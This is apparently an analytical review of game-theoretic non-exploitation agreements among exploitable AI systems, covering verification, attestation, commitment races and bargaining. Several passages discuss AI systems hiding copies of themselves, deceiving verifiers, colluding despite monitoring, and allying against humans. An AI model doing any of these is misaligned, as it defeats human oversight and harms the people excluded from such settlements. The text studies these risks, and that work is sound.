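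An AI system that relies on a language model to read its rival's code may be misled by the model's errors. Suppose each party restrains itself only if its model judges the other's program to be safe, and the model is wrong 12% of the time, independently for each program. Two parties that follow this rule then get about 2.87 each on average, while an exploiter facing one of them gets only 1 + 4 × 0.12 = 1.48. Random errors at this rate therefore do little to undermine restraint.

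But an exploiter would search for code that the reader misjudges, and it would gain by exploiting once it could fool the reader more than about 47% of the time. The 88% measures performance on typical inputs, while an agreement depends on adversarial robustness, which by assumption these systems lack. Scrambled names are only a mild test of this robustness, because they were not chosen to mislead. Formal proofs have an advantage here, because a rival cannot fool a proof checker with persuasive code.

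### When the other program is only partly visible

Program games assume that each party sees everything. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a probability for each program the other party might be using. Each of these programs has a level of caution, α. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would restrain itself towards, and restrains itself if the total is at least α.

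In one of their models, with an α of 0.8, mutual exploitation was the only outcome when the parties' information removed 47% of their uncertainty about each other's program. At 48%, full restraint became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With an α of 1, the parties had to know each other's program exactly. A less cautious program needs less information, but loses DupocBot's guarantee that nobody can exploit it. The jump between 47% and 48% is probably partly due to only eight programs being available.

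More generally, information about a rival's system, however detailed, can support an agreement only if it limits what the system could do. If each party can change what its program does without changing what the other party sees, the only possible outcomes are those of the original game, so both exploit. For example, testing a rival's system on sample inputs cannot support an agreement if the system can tell tests from real situations and behave differently in each.

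Duclaux and colleagues treat their findings mainly as a warning. People may want some AI systems to monitor others and report misbehaviour, but transparency that helps the systems cooperate could also help them collude.

### What "provably incapable of attacking" would require

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave imagines AI systems that modify themselves to be provably incapable of attacking the other members of an agreement. This goes well beyond a program game, in which a program chooses once between two labelled actions.

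A real AI system sends messages, makes trades and runs code, and any of these actions might be an attack. To prove that they won't attack one another, the members would first have to define an attack formally. They might manage this for breaking into a member's computers or destroying its hardware, but manipulation would be much harder to define. An early agreement might therefore ban sabotage but leave members free to deceive one another.

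The proof would also have to cover every input. DupocBot only needs a proof of what the other program does when given DupocBot's code. But an outsider who can exploit a member can direct it against the others, even if that member is willing to keep the agreement. A "provably incapable" member would therefore have to be provably robust to adversarial attack, and nobody has achieved adversarial robustness.

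This is not quite a contradiction, because the guarantee covers only one kind of behaviour. A system could remain easy to cheat in trade and still be unable to send commands to another member's weapons. The most promising design may be a small conventional program that sits between the AI system and the outside world and blocks forbidden actions, even if the AI system has been manipulated into attempting them. Engineers can already verify small programs of this kind. But such a filter can block only what it can recognise without judgement, so its designers still face the problem of defining an attack.

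Restricting a system's own actions would also leave gaps. The system could build a new one that the agreement does not bind, or pay an outsider to attack for it. The agreement would have to cover copies, successors and hired outsiders, and stay in force through every repair and retraining. In a program game, by contrast, the programs never change after the players submit them.

Making a system completely unable to attack other members of an agreement might even be undesirable. DupocBot can still exploit a partner whose program no longer gives it a proof of restraint, so the partner does not benefit from replacing its program. A system that can never attack members cannot respond this way to one that cheats, so the agreement needs a rule for when a cheater stops being a member. If expulsion is too easy, members could expel a victim and then attack it, but if it is too hard, a cheater would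 keep its protection while exploiting the rest.

Gleave suggests that sufficiently capable AI systems might do the necessary research on cooperation themselves. The Lean formalization offers some support, since language models wrote most of its code in about two months. But people chose the definitions, and choosing a definition may be the hardest part of a non-exploitation agreement.

The design with a filter would also let members keep their AI systems and those systems' weaknesses private, because they would need to show one another only the filter and its proof. They would still have to convince one another that they were running the filter they had shown and that nothing could bypass it.

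## Checking and keeping an agreement

A member of a non-exploitation agreement has to convince the others that it has bound itself. Gleave concedes that it might be hard to verify that a system has modified itself as promised, but he does not ask how good the verification would have to be. We can get a first answer from the payoff table.

### How reliable the check must be

Suppose two parties play the game in the table once, and one checks the other's commitment first. If the checker accepts the commitment, it restrains itself. If it rejects it, both parties exploit and get 1 each. The checker rejects a false commitment with probability v and a true one with probability f.

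A party that commits honestly gets 3 if it passes and 1 if it fails, which averages

3(1 − f) + f = 3 − 2f

A cheat gets 5 if it passes and 1 if it fails, which averages

5(1 − v) + v = 5 − 4v

Honesty pays when 3 − 2f ≥ 5 − 4v, and therefore when

v ≥ 0.5 + 0.5f

If f is 0.1, the check has to catch at least 55% of cheats. At exactly 55%, honest parties and cheats both average 2.8.

This minimum for v is low, but it rises with the gain from cheating. If a successful cheat got J instead of 5, v would have to be at least (J − 3 + 2f)/(J − 1). With the same f, this is 91% for a J of 21 and 98% for a J of 101. A check that is good enough to prevent theft may therefore fail to stop a member that could take over everything.

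Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose the members catch 95% of cheats that run a different program from the one they showed and 90% of those that break the promise in a later update, but only 30% of those that hide a copy. A cheat will then hide a copy, so v is 0.3 and the agreement fails.

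### Whether the program shown is the one running

Some chips that run AI systems can already provide evidence of what they are running, through a process called attestation. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads at launch and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A rival can compare this fingerprint with that of the program it has examined.

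In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) extended attestation to large language models. Their system can certify how an owner fine-tuned a model, how the model scored in an evaluation, or that it produced the answers in a particular chat, without revealing the model or its training data. On an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 chip, the system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

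A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show how it will behave or rule out that someone has manipulated it since launch. Members would still need a proof about the program's behaviour, which is realistic today for a small filter but not for a large neural network. Chantasantitam and colleagues have a machine-checked proof, but it covers only their protocol for exchanging evidence. It assumes that the hardware works as described, and they exclude physical attacks on it.

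In an agreement between rivals, physical attacks are the main worry, because the party with a reason to cheat owns the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used the device to extract a signing key from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted and up to date. With the key, they could run programs without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation by presenting evidence from a different computer. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix its current processors with an update.

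*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the root secret behind the signatures of one generation of AMD server processors. Even when the owner is honest, rivals have to trust the manufacturer. According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), the chain of certificates ends with Intel for one of the two leading designs and with AMD for the other. A government might hesitate to rely on a company in a rival country for its security.

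Inspection can make up for some of this. Chuang and colleagues mention accepting signatures only from processors known to be in secure places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas most of the more technical methods need years of research. Members would then use attestation to learn what a machine is running, and inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with it.

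### Copies and hidden successors

Even perfect attestation covers only the machines that a member declares, so a member could still hide a copy or successor on an undeclared machine. Formal proof cannot solve this problem, because proving a property of one program does not rule out the existence of another.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The owner would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This could expose secret work in a known data centre, but the proposal explicitly excludes undeclared hardware.

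Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, enforcement will first fail at finding hidden hardware. They expect members to be able to track new chips, because so few companies can make them, but existing chips are harder to track. They cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the facilities of only 15%. That search covered only large sites, so a more thorough one could find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use over 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

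A copy of a model is harder to find than a training project, because it needs no chips until someone runs it. Members could instead try to prevent copying. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting a model so that only monitored chips can decrypt it. This would not affect copies a member made before joining the agreement.

People are another source of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests interviewing researchers, technicians and hardware vendors, and running sting operations against anyone who trades in unmonitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on research, some of them aimed at secret projects. Baker and colleagues caution that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how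 loyal they are. Unlike a government hiding a data centre, which needs many accomplices, an AI system might be able to hide a copy of itself without any.

### Keeping the promise through later changes

An AI system that repairs or improves itself gets a new fingerprint each time, so the others have to check it again. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of honest members, an honest member has a 52% chance of at least one wrongful rejection in seven updates. The members should therefore not respond to the first rejection by exploiting one another. If a rejected member gets a second, independent check, and only two rejections count, the chance of wrongful rejection per update falls from 10% to 1%. This also lowers a v of 0.8 to 0.64, which is still enough.

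Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss binding successors to an agreement through a chain of promises in which each AI system refuses to help develop a successor unless that successor is bound by the same promise. They expect this to be extremely difficult. Developers cannot yet make even one system reliably refuse certain requests, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A chain that worked could also be dangerous, because people might need to correct an AI system's goals later and the same technique could lock in bad rules as easily as good ones.

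A filter on the AI system's actions would avoid part of this problem, since a proof about the filter stays valid when the AI system behind it changes. But inspectors would also have to consider what the AI system invents. Patell and Guest point out that a system that never attacks anyone could still do research that leads to a new weapon, which its owner could then use without the system.

### When the verifier is exploitable too

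The premise that every AI system stays exploitable seems to undermine any agreement about exploitation, because a system that checks the others can itself be deceived, and an outsider can turn even an honest member against the rest.

Deceiving the verifier lowers v, while hijacking an honest member in effect raises f, because the victim cannot easily tell a hijacked member from a treacherous one. Suppose v is 0.9 and f is 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.55. If cheats learn to deceive the verifier and v falls to 0.6, the agreement still holds. It also holds if v stays at 0.9 and hijackings raise f to 0.3, which raises the threshold to 0.65. If both happen, v is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.65, so honesty is no longer the better strategy.

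Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by all sides could examine members' models without revealing their secrets, though this depends on favourable developments in the technology. Such a verifier would be an especially attractive target because, if all members relied on it, a cheat that deceived it would deceive them all.

But a verifier may only need to resist deception about one property, which can be simple, rather than be robust in general. Patell and Guest compare two restrictions on weapons. A weapon that fires only if its owner is under attack has to recognise an attack. The owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might disguise a real one to keep it locked. A weapon that switches itself off outside a certain area only has to determine its location, which is a much narrower problem, though deception is still possible. Counting chips, comparing fingerprints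 and checking a formal proof are similarly narrow tasks, and none of them requires an AI system's judgement.

Members can also combine verifiers that are too weak on their own. Suppose each of three verifiers catches 40% of cheats and wrongly rejects 10% of honest members, and a member fails if any verifier rejects it. If their errors are independent, together they catch 78% of cheats and reject 27% of honest members. The threshold is then 64%, so the combination is strong enough even though no single verifier is. If the same trick gets past all three, however, combining them is no better than using one.

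Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips. Three use technology: features built into the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. An exploit that defeats the technical methods would not necessarily defeat the human ones. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done, and it is unclear how well the human methods work.

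Where members cannot prevent cheating, they may be able to limit what it earns. Let g be the most that an undetected cheat can gain on top of the 3 from mutual restraint. Honesty then pays if

v ≥ (g + 2f)/(g + 2)

In the original table g is 2, so the check has to catch 55% of cheats when f is 0.1. If members could limit the gain from cheating to 10% of what restraint yields, g would be 0.3 and the check would have to catch only 22%. They might do this by spreading their resources over separate systems, delaying large transfers and keeping backups offline. These measures also have to withstand exploits, but a time lock on transfers is much simpler than an AI system.

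The circularity is therefore most serious for agreements that require proof that an AI system will behave well in general. An agreement that restricts a few physical or digital actions and limits the damage when a check fails could work even if its members' judgement stays exploitable.

### What counts as a breach

A narrow agreement is easier to check, but leaves more forms of exploitation unpunished. An agreement could rule out intrusion by banning members from running code or changing data on one another's computers without permission.

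A similar ban on all deception would be too broad. Negotiators routinely exaggerate how willing they are to walk away, so almost everyone would break it.

Hard bargaining, by contrast, does not have to exploit a weakness in the other system. If A is the only supplier of electricity and charges B a very high price, B may still be serving its own goals by paying. But if A gets B to pay that price by including a meaningless phrase that makes B accept any price, A has exploited B, even without breaking into B or saying anything false. One possible test is whether B would still have agreed if it had understood how A was influencing it. A judge that can itself be exploited might be unable to apply this test reliably.

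The checks that Baker and colleagues describe work only for rules about measurable properties of models, data and code. Members could likewise limit measurable losses instead of judging what caused them. They could start from the 10% loss per trade that Gleave would tolerate, but the limit would have to apply to total losses over a period, because a system that lost 10% of its resources in each of seven trades would have less than half left. A rule about losses would also flag members whose partners had made a bad investment, which would raise f.

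Members could also treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses access. This helps when exploitation is hard to detect, because everyone can see a refusal.

Hijacked members are the hardest case. If the agreement excused them, any cheat could claim to have been hijacked. If it expelled them, an outsider could break up the agreement by hijacking one member after another. As a compromise, the agreement could require the owner of a hijacked system to pay for the damage and accept an inspection, and expel the system only if the owner refused.

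### What inspectors learn

Arms control inspections can reveal secrets. Baker and colleagues write that it has been politically crucial for verification methods not to leak information that creates serious security risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in an AI data centre could learn about its hardware and that hardware's vulnerabilities.

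This problem is worse for systems that nobody can make robust. An inspector who studies a system closely enough to trust it may also learn how to exploit it, as the Go adversary did through access to KataGo's network. Suppose the members can fall back on deterrence if the agreement fails, with retaliation that does 10 units of damage. If inspections raise the disarming probability, π, from 0.5 to 0.8, deterrence no longer works. Members might then prefer not to join, even if they intended to keep the agreement.

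Inspections can protect members' secrets by revealing only whether a member has passed. Scher and Thiergart describe tests that run inside protected hardware, using code both sides have approved, so neither side sees the other's secrets. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* recommends developing verification tools openly and offering large rewards for finding flaws in them, so neither side can easily hide a back door.

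Scher and Thiergart emphasise that members can often use physical access in place of technology that is not ready yet, but more access also gives inspectors more opportunities to find weaknesses.

### Outsiders

Gleave's agreement protects only its members, which gives others a reason to join.

But members may not want to admit everyone. In the payoff table, a member gets 5 from exploiting an outsider that cannot retaliate and 3 from a fellow member. Strong systems therefore have a reason to make peace with one another and keep exploiting weak ones. That would also harm people who depend on the weak systems, even if every member kept the agreement.

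Members need a defence against strong outsiders, but a weapon that works on an outsider may also work on a member. Banning such weapons leaves members exposed, while allowing them means each member has to trust the others not to misuse them. A filter that permits attacks only on outsiders would have to distinguish members from outsiders, and a cheat could try to disguise a member as an outsider.

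Members could also try to keep outsiders weak. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include refusing outsiders access to cloud computing and restricting exports of AI chips and the equipment to make them. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls reduce the number of governments that have to join an agreement. But outsiders may see these measures as hostile and have more reason to build their own chips or hide the ones they have.

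### A state that wants to prove its restraint

The closest worked-out case is about a state. Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do if AI were about to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals. The United States would want to convince its rivals that it would not use this advantage to threaten their survival, because they might otherwise go to war to stop it from gaining the advantage.

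The paper identifies two obstacles. In the power shift problem, a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. In the type shift problem, a country's intentions can change because it gets new leaders or because power changes the leaders it has.

In this model, a promise is credible only if an aggressive leader would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination. Suppose domination is worth 100 to such a leader. If breaking the promise loses it 20, it still gains 80 overall. If it instead spends 20 in advance to demonstrate good intentions, that money is gone whatever it does later, so it still gains the full 100 by dominating. An aggressive leader would spend the 20, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack, so expensive gestures reveal little about who can be trusted.

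Patell and Guest look for penalties that would still work after the change in power. The United States could place many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. However, the United States might be able to retake the chips by force, and nobody knows how many it would need to place abroad. It could also build a mechanism that automatically cuts the power to its own important military data centres if it strikes first. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent, because United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. The more damage such a mechanism can do, the more its owner has to fear that a rival will trigger it with false evidence.

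They conclude that it would be hard to reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain this advantage and want to use it. A less certain rival would need less reassurance. Suppose the rival counts domination by the United States as a loss of 100 and war now as a loss of 30, so it fights if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30%. It thinks there is an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States will get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplying these gives a 45% chance of domination, so the rival fights. If new safeguards lower only the last figure to 50%, the chance of domination falls to 28% and the rival waits. Imperfect evidence of restraint can therefore prevent a war, even if it would not convince a sceptic.

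Permanently exploitable AI systems would have less of this helpful uncertainty, because each would know that a disarming attack on it was possible. But in an agreement among near equals, a member that cheats might fail and face retaliation, whereas the dominant state in *Demonstrating Restraint* has nothing to fear from its victims. The dominant state also has far more to gain, which corresponds to a high J and a required v close to 1. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while no member is far ahead, and members would need better checks as soon as one began to pull ahead.

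## Bargaining over the terms

Reliable checks would let AI systems trust an agreement, but the systems would still have to decide its terms. The payoff table leaves out this problem by giving both parties 3 for mutual restraint. In practice, two systems could divide the benefits of peace in many ways, and each would prefer a division that favours itself. They might fail to agree on a division, or agree on one that harms a third party.

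### Why rational parties fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fight, when both sides always lose something by fighting and would do better to agree on the likely result in advance. In his example, two players can divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

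Fearon finds two convincing answers. One is that each side has private information and a motive to misstate it. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, fighting seems worth $55 to each, and no division of $100 can give both that much. They could compare their information, but a weak party gains by pretending to be strong, so neither has reason to believe the other.

Proving one's strength can also reduce it. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, largely because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's leaders understood both armies much better, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely.

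The other answer is that a party may be unable to commit itself when power is shifting. Suppose A and B divide 100 every round and value each round 90% as much as the one before. If they go to war, each loses 50 once, and the winner takes everything from then on. Each has a 50% chance of winning now, but A's chance will be 90% from the next round on. War now is worth 450 to each, while an equal division forever is worth 500, so both prefer the equal division.

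But once A is stronger, it can demand 95 per round, because fighting would then be worth only 5 per round to B. Even if A gave B all of the first 100, peace would be worth only 100 + 45 = 145 to B. B therefore attacks at once. It knows A's intentions perfectly and does not expect A ever to attack, but, as Fearon says of declining states, it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. If whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins 75% of the time, each player can expect $55 from a surprise attack, so any division leaves at least one of them tempted to attack. Fearon notes that repeated dealings do not help if the victim may not survive, which matches the earlier result for a high disarming probability, π. He doubts that a first-strike advantage alone has caused many wars, since the states that fought in 1914 had previously lived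 in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer divisions are acceptable to both sides.

Concessions can shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. An AI system would face the same risk if it tried to settle a dispute by giving computers or network access to a rival.

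### What inspection would remove

AI systems that can read each other's code might rely less on each other's claims. But an exploit loses value once its target has seen it, so a strong system might refuse inspection just as a weak one would. Its rivals could not then tell whether it was strong or weak.

Inspection might also leave the parties disagreeing about who would win. Fearon argues that perfectly rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, but that real analysts may not, because the question is so complex. Permanently exploitable systems would have weaknesses that neither they nor their inspectors had found, so two systems could study the same code and still both expect to win.

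Inspection alone does not solve the commitment problem. In the example above, B attacks even though A and B have no secrets from each other. B needs a restriction that will still bind A when A is stronger, so reading A's program helps B only if A cannot replace it later. Alternatively, A could give up some of its new strength. Fearon cites an old European practice in which states that gained territory let others make compensating gains, which reduced the others' incentive to attack.

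### Threats and the race to commit

The ability to make binding commitments would solve this problem, but Hammond and colleagues warn that it also makes threats credible. A party that can bind itself to retaliate can deter attacks, but it can also extort payment by binding itself to attack anyone who refuses.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents could race to make commitments before one another. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation arose. Such agents give in to credible threats and threaten anyone they expect to give in. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by throwing out the steering wheel. If both drivers do this without knowing that the other has, they crash.

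In Kokotajlo's account, a rival's commitment can influence a party only if the party learns of it before making its own. Each party therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little, though the parties would collectively benefit from thinking longer.

Even parties that only want to resist bullying can end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early on to punishing unreasonable demands, then discover years later that they define "unreasonable" differently. For example, suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of a resource, of which B can use at most 50. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which means 67 for A and 33 for B. If A insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky and B on Nash, their demands add up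 to 117, and each regards the other as a bully even though both demands follow from a respectable theory.

Kokotajlo argues that even highly capable systems may fail to foresee this, because the pressure to commit acts on them before they have thought the matter through. He also argues that AI systems might carry out ruinous threats more often than people, who seldom do so today, because an AI system could bind itself simply by changing its code and might be harder to retaliate against. He accepts that reputation usually stops people from giving in to bullies, but expects it to restrain AI systems less. He says he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

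### Two demands for 60%

For example, in the payoff table, mutual restraint yields 6 in total and mutual exploitation 2, so an agreement creates a gain of 4. Suppose each party either binds itself to demand 60% of this gain or stays flexible. Two flexible parties divide the gain equally, and a flexible party accepts 40% if the other demands 60%. If both bind themselves to demand 60%, neither can lower its demand, so they reach no agreement and exploit each other.

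| | Other stays flexible | Other demands 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 3, 3 | 2.6, 3.4 |
| **Demand 60%** | 3.4, 2.6 | 1, 1 |

Let r be one party's estimate of the probability that the other has bound itself. Demanding 60% has an expected value of 3.4(1 − r) + r, and staying flexible has one of 3(1 − r) + 2.6r, so the demand is better if r is below 20%. If each party puts r at 10%, both reason correctly that they should make the demand, but because both are wrong about the other, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had stayed flexible.

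There is also an equilibrium in which each party makes the demand 20% of the time, so they clash in 4% of cases and average 2.92 each. Larger demands make the outcome worse. If the parties can demand 90%, a party gains by doing so as long as r is below 80%, because the larger demand wins more and a flexible party has less to lose by risking a clash. In the corresponding equilibrium, they clash 64% of the time and average only 1.72 each.

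A delay before commitments become binding could help, because two parties that had both demanded 60% could discover the clash and withdraw. But each would prefer the other to withdraw, so the race might start again over who gives way.

A party can also discourage excessive demands by visibly committing itself to reject some of them. If it accepts a demand for 60% only 80% of the time, the other party averages 0.8 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.92, less than the 3 it would get from an equal division. A party that makes the demand by mistake still usually reaches an agreement. The deterrent works only if the other party learns of the policy before binding itself.

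### Making conflict less harmful

Another approach is to let the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but change what happens afterwards. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they do not have to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022 for people who send representatives to negotiate for them. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate them with two parties who would go to war over territory. The parties could instead tell their representatives to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would. If the territory is worth 100, each side would lose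 20 by fighting, and one side has a 70% chance of winning, then war is worth 50 to that side and 10 to the other, while the lottery is worth 70 and 30.

Making conflict less destructive can leave both parties worse off, because it can make them bolder. Suppose that a clash in the 60% game left each party with 2 instead of 1. Demanding 60% would then be the better choice as long as r was below 40%. In the new equilibrium, the parties would clash 16% of the time instead of 4%, and their average payoff would fall from 2.92 to 2.84.

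*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this by changing all the payoffs together. The parties first bind themselves to act in a certain way on the result of a symbolic game, then play that game, perhaps by writing down their choices. The table shows the paper's version of Chicken.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the symbolic game |
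|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Rescaling all of a player's payoffs like this does not change which choices are best, so neither player has a reason to dare more often. Whoever would have won still wins, but no result is worse for either player and most are better.

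The improvement comes from letting the second player concede, an option it would never choose alone. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. If the first player dares and the second swerves on paper, the second concedes in reality and the first transfers 3 to it, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both dare on paper, they draw lots to decide whether they crash in reality, with probability 5/12, or both swerve.

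This approach needs three things:

- The players have to be able to bind themselves jointly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards.
- They have to expect that they would play the symbolic game just as they would have played the original.
- The original game has to leave room for improvement, which is often the hardest condition to meet.

In the 60% game, a rescaling of this kind cannot make one party better off without making the other worse off. The parties already split the full 6 in three of the four outcomes, so neither can gain there unless the other loses. Each party's payoffs of 3.4 and 2.6 therefore have to stay the same. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including the 1 from a clash. Side payments between the parties do not help.

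According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld, an outsider can help in almost any game where the total payoff is not fixed. Suppose an outsider expects the parties to clash in 4% of cases. The parties promise that if both demand 60%, they will make peace anyway, keep 1.08 each and give the outsider the remaining 3.84. In all other cases, the outsider pays each of them 0.08. The outsider breaks even on average. Every payoff in the table rises by 0.08, so the incentives don't change, but the parties average 3 instead of 2.92. The outsider has to trust them not to coordinate their choices so that they never clash and always collect the payment.

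The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, considers safe Pareto improvements unusually robust because they do not shift bargaining power. It also warns that AI systems or people might first lock in commitments that rule out these improvements. For example, a system that has committed to punishing every clash in full can no longer accept a milder substitute.

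### Programs that renegotiate

The folk theorem in an earlier section showed that programs that read each other can sustain many agreements, but independently built programs may aim for different ones. DiGiovanni, Clifton and colleagues object that most work on such programs studies equilibria and ignores the possibility that the players fail to coordinate on one.

In one example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting for their owners. The first owner gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, while the second gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2. Slot 3 gives each of them 1, and without a meeting both get nothing. Each owner thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that never yields. Each therefore submits a program that never yields, and no meeting takes place. The owners fail to agree even though their programs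 can read each other perfectly, because each owner has to choose a program before knowing what the other will choose.

A renegotiating program first works out what both default programs would do. If the result would be wasteful, and the other program also renegotiates and proposes the same improvement, both carry it out. Otherwise, the renegotiating program follows its default. In the scheduling example, the two programs could replace any clash with slot 3.

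DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for given beliefs about the other players, a renegotiating version of a program is never worse for its owner than the original. The result holds only if the owner is certain that nobody will punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. The programs must also recognise each other as renegotiators, which is easy in theory because each can read the other's code exactly.

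The players may disagree about which improvement to choose. To reduce this problem, each program can announce a set of acceptable improvements that depends on the other's set, and the two then pick a result that appears in both. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if we also assume nobody punishes certain additions to these sets, players have no reason to refuse terms that guarantee each of them at least its lowest payoff among the efficient results. A result is efficient if no other result would make one player better off without making another worse off.

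In the 60% game, this guaranteed minimum is 2.6, far better than the 1 that players get if they fail to agree. If either party could demand the whole gain, however, the minimum would be 1, no better than failing to agree. Players can also remain stuck at the minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

Renegotiation can also leave both parties worse off by changing their earlier choices. If a clash in the 60% game always ended with 2.6 each, demanding 60% would never be worse than staying flexible. Both parties would demand it and get 2.6, less than the 2.92 they average when they fear a clash and seldom make the demand. The proof does not rule this out, because it takes each player's beliefs about the others as given. Renegotiation is therefore most valuable to parties that would otherwise clash often.

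### Where humans stand

AI systems that solved all these problems could still leave people out of the settlement. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, argues that AI systems with conflicting goals would settle with one another at human expense because they could negotiate with one another much faster and more precisely than with people. The essay compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they talk to each other far more often, find out what the tribe is planning, and make each other better offers.

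Parties that bargain faster could shut out slower ones. Suppose two AI systems and humanity are bargaining over 100 units, and any two of them can divide the whole amount and leave the third with nothing. If the AI systems agree on 50 each, people can offer one of them 60. The other system can then offer it 65, and the offers can continue without end. No division is stable until two parties bind themselves to it, and two AI systems that exchange thousands of offers while people prepare one are likely to reach a binding deal first.

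One reader of the essay objects that AI systems that care somewhat about people would form a coalition around humans, and that misaligned systems would unite only in response. So the argument also depends on how many powerful systems care about people. In the essay's more ambitious versions, the systems read one another's code or build a joint successor. Both are riskier for systems that can exploit one another, but neither is needed for fast negotiation.

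Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a co-author of *The Polarity Problem*, argue that giving AI systems legal rights could make peace with people profitable for them. By default, they say, people and AI systems with different goals are in a prisoner's dilemma. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could make many small trades that would be worth more to both than war. This depends on people still having something worth buying. They might, even if AI is better at every task, because a system with limited computing power might prefer to use it for its most valuable work and pay people to do the rest.

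In the repeated game, an AI system does better by keeping the peace only if trade is worth enough to it. Let R be its payoff from peaceful trade in each round. Suppose that the discount factor δ is 0.9 and that the system gets 5 by exploiting people. If people could always retaliate, R would have to be at least 1.4 for peace to be the better choice. If an attack had a 50% chance of disarming them, R would have to be at least 3.2. Legal rights can raise R, but they do not lower the chance that an attack disarms people. Salib and Goldstein explicitly set aside the most capable systems, which may not need people or have any reason to fear them.

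Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers how people might fare in bargaining with AI systems as those systems become more capable. A bargain guarantees each party only what it would get if bargaining failed. For people, this could be less than they had before AI, because AI systems might take land and energy that people now use. A settlement could therefore be peaceful and efficient and still leave people worse off than if AI had never existed.

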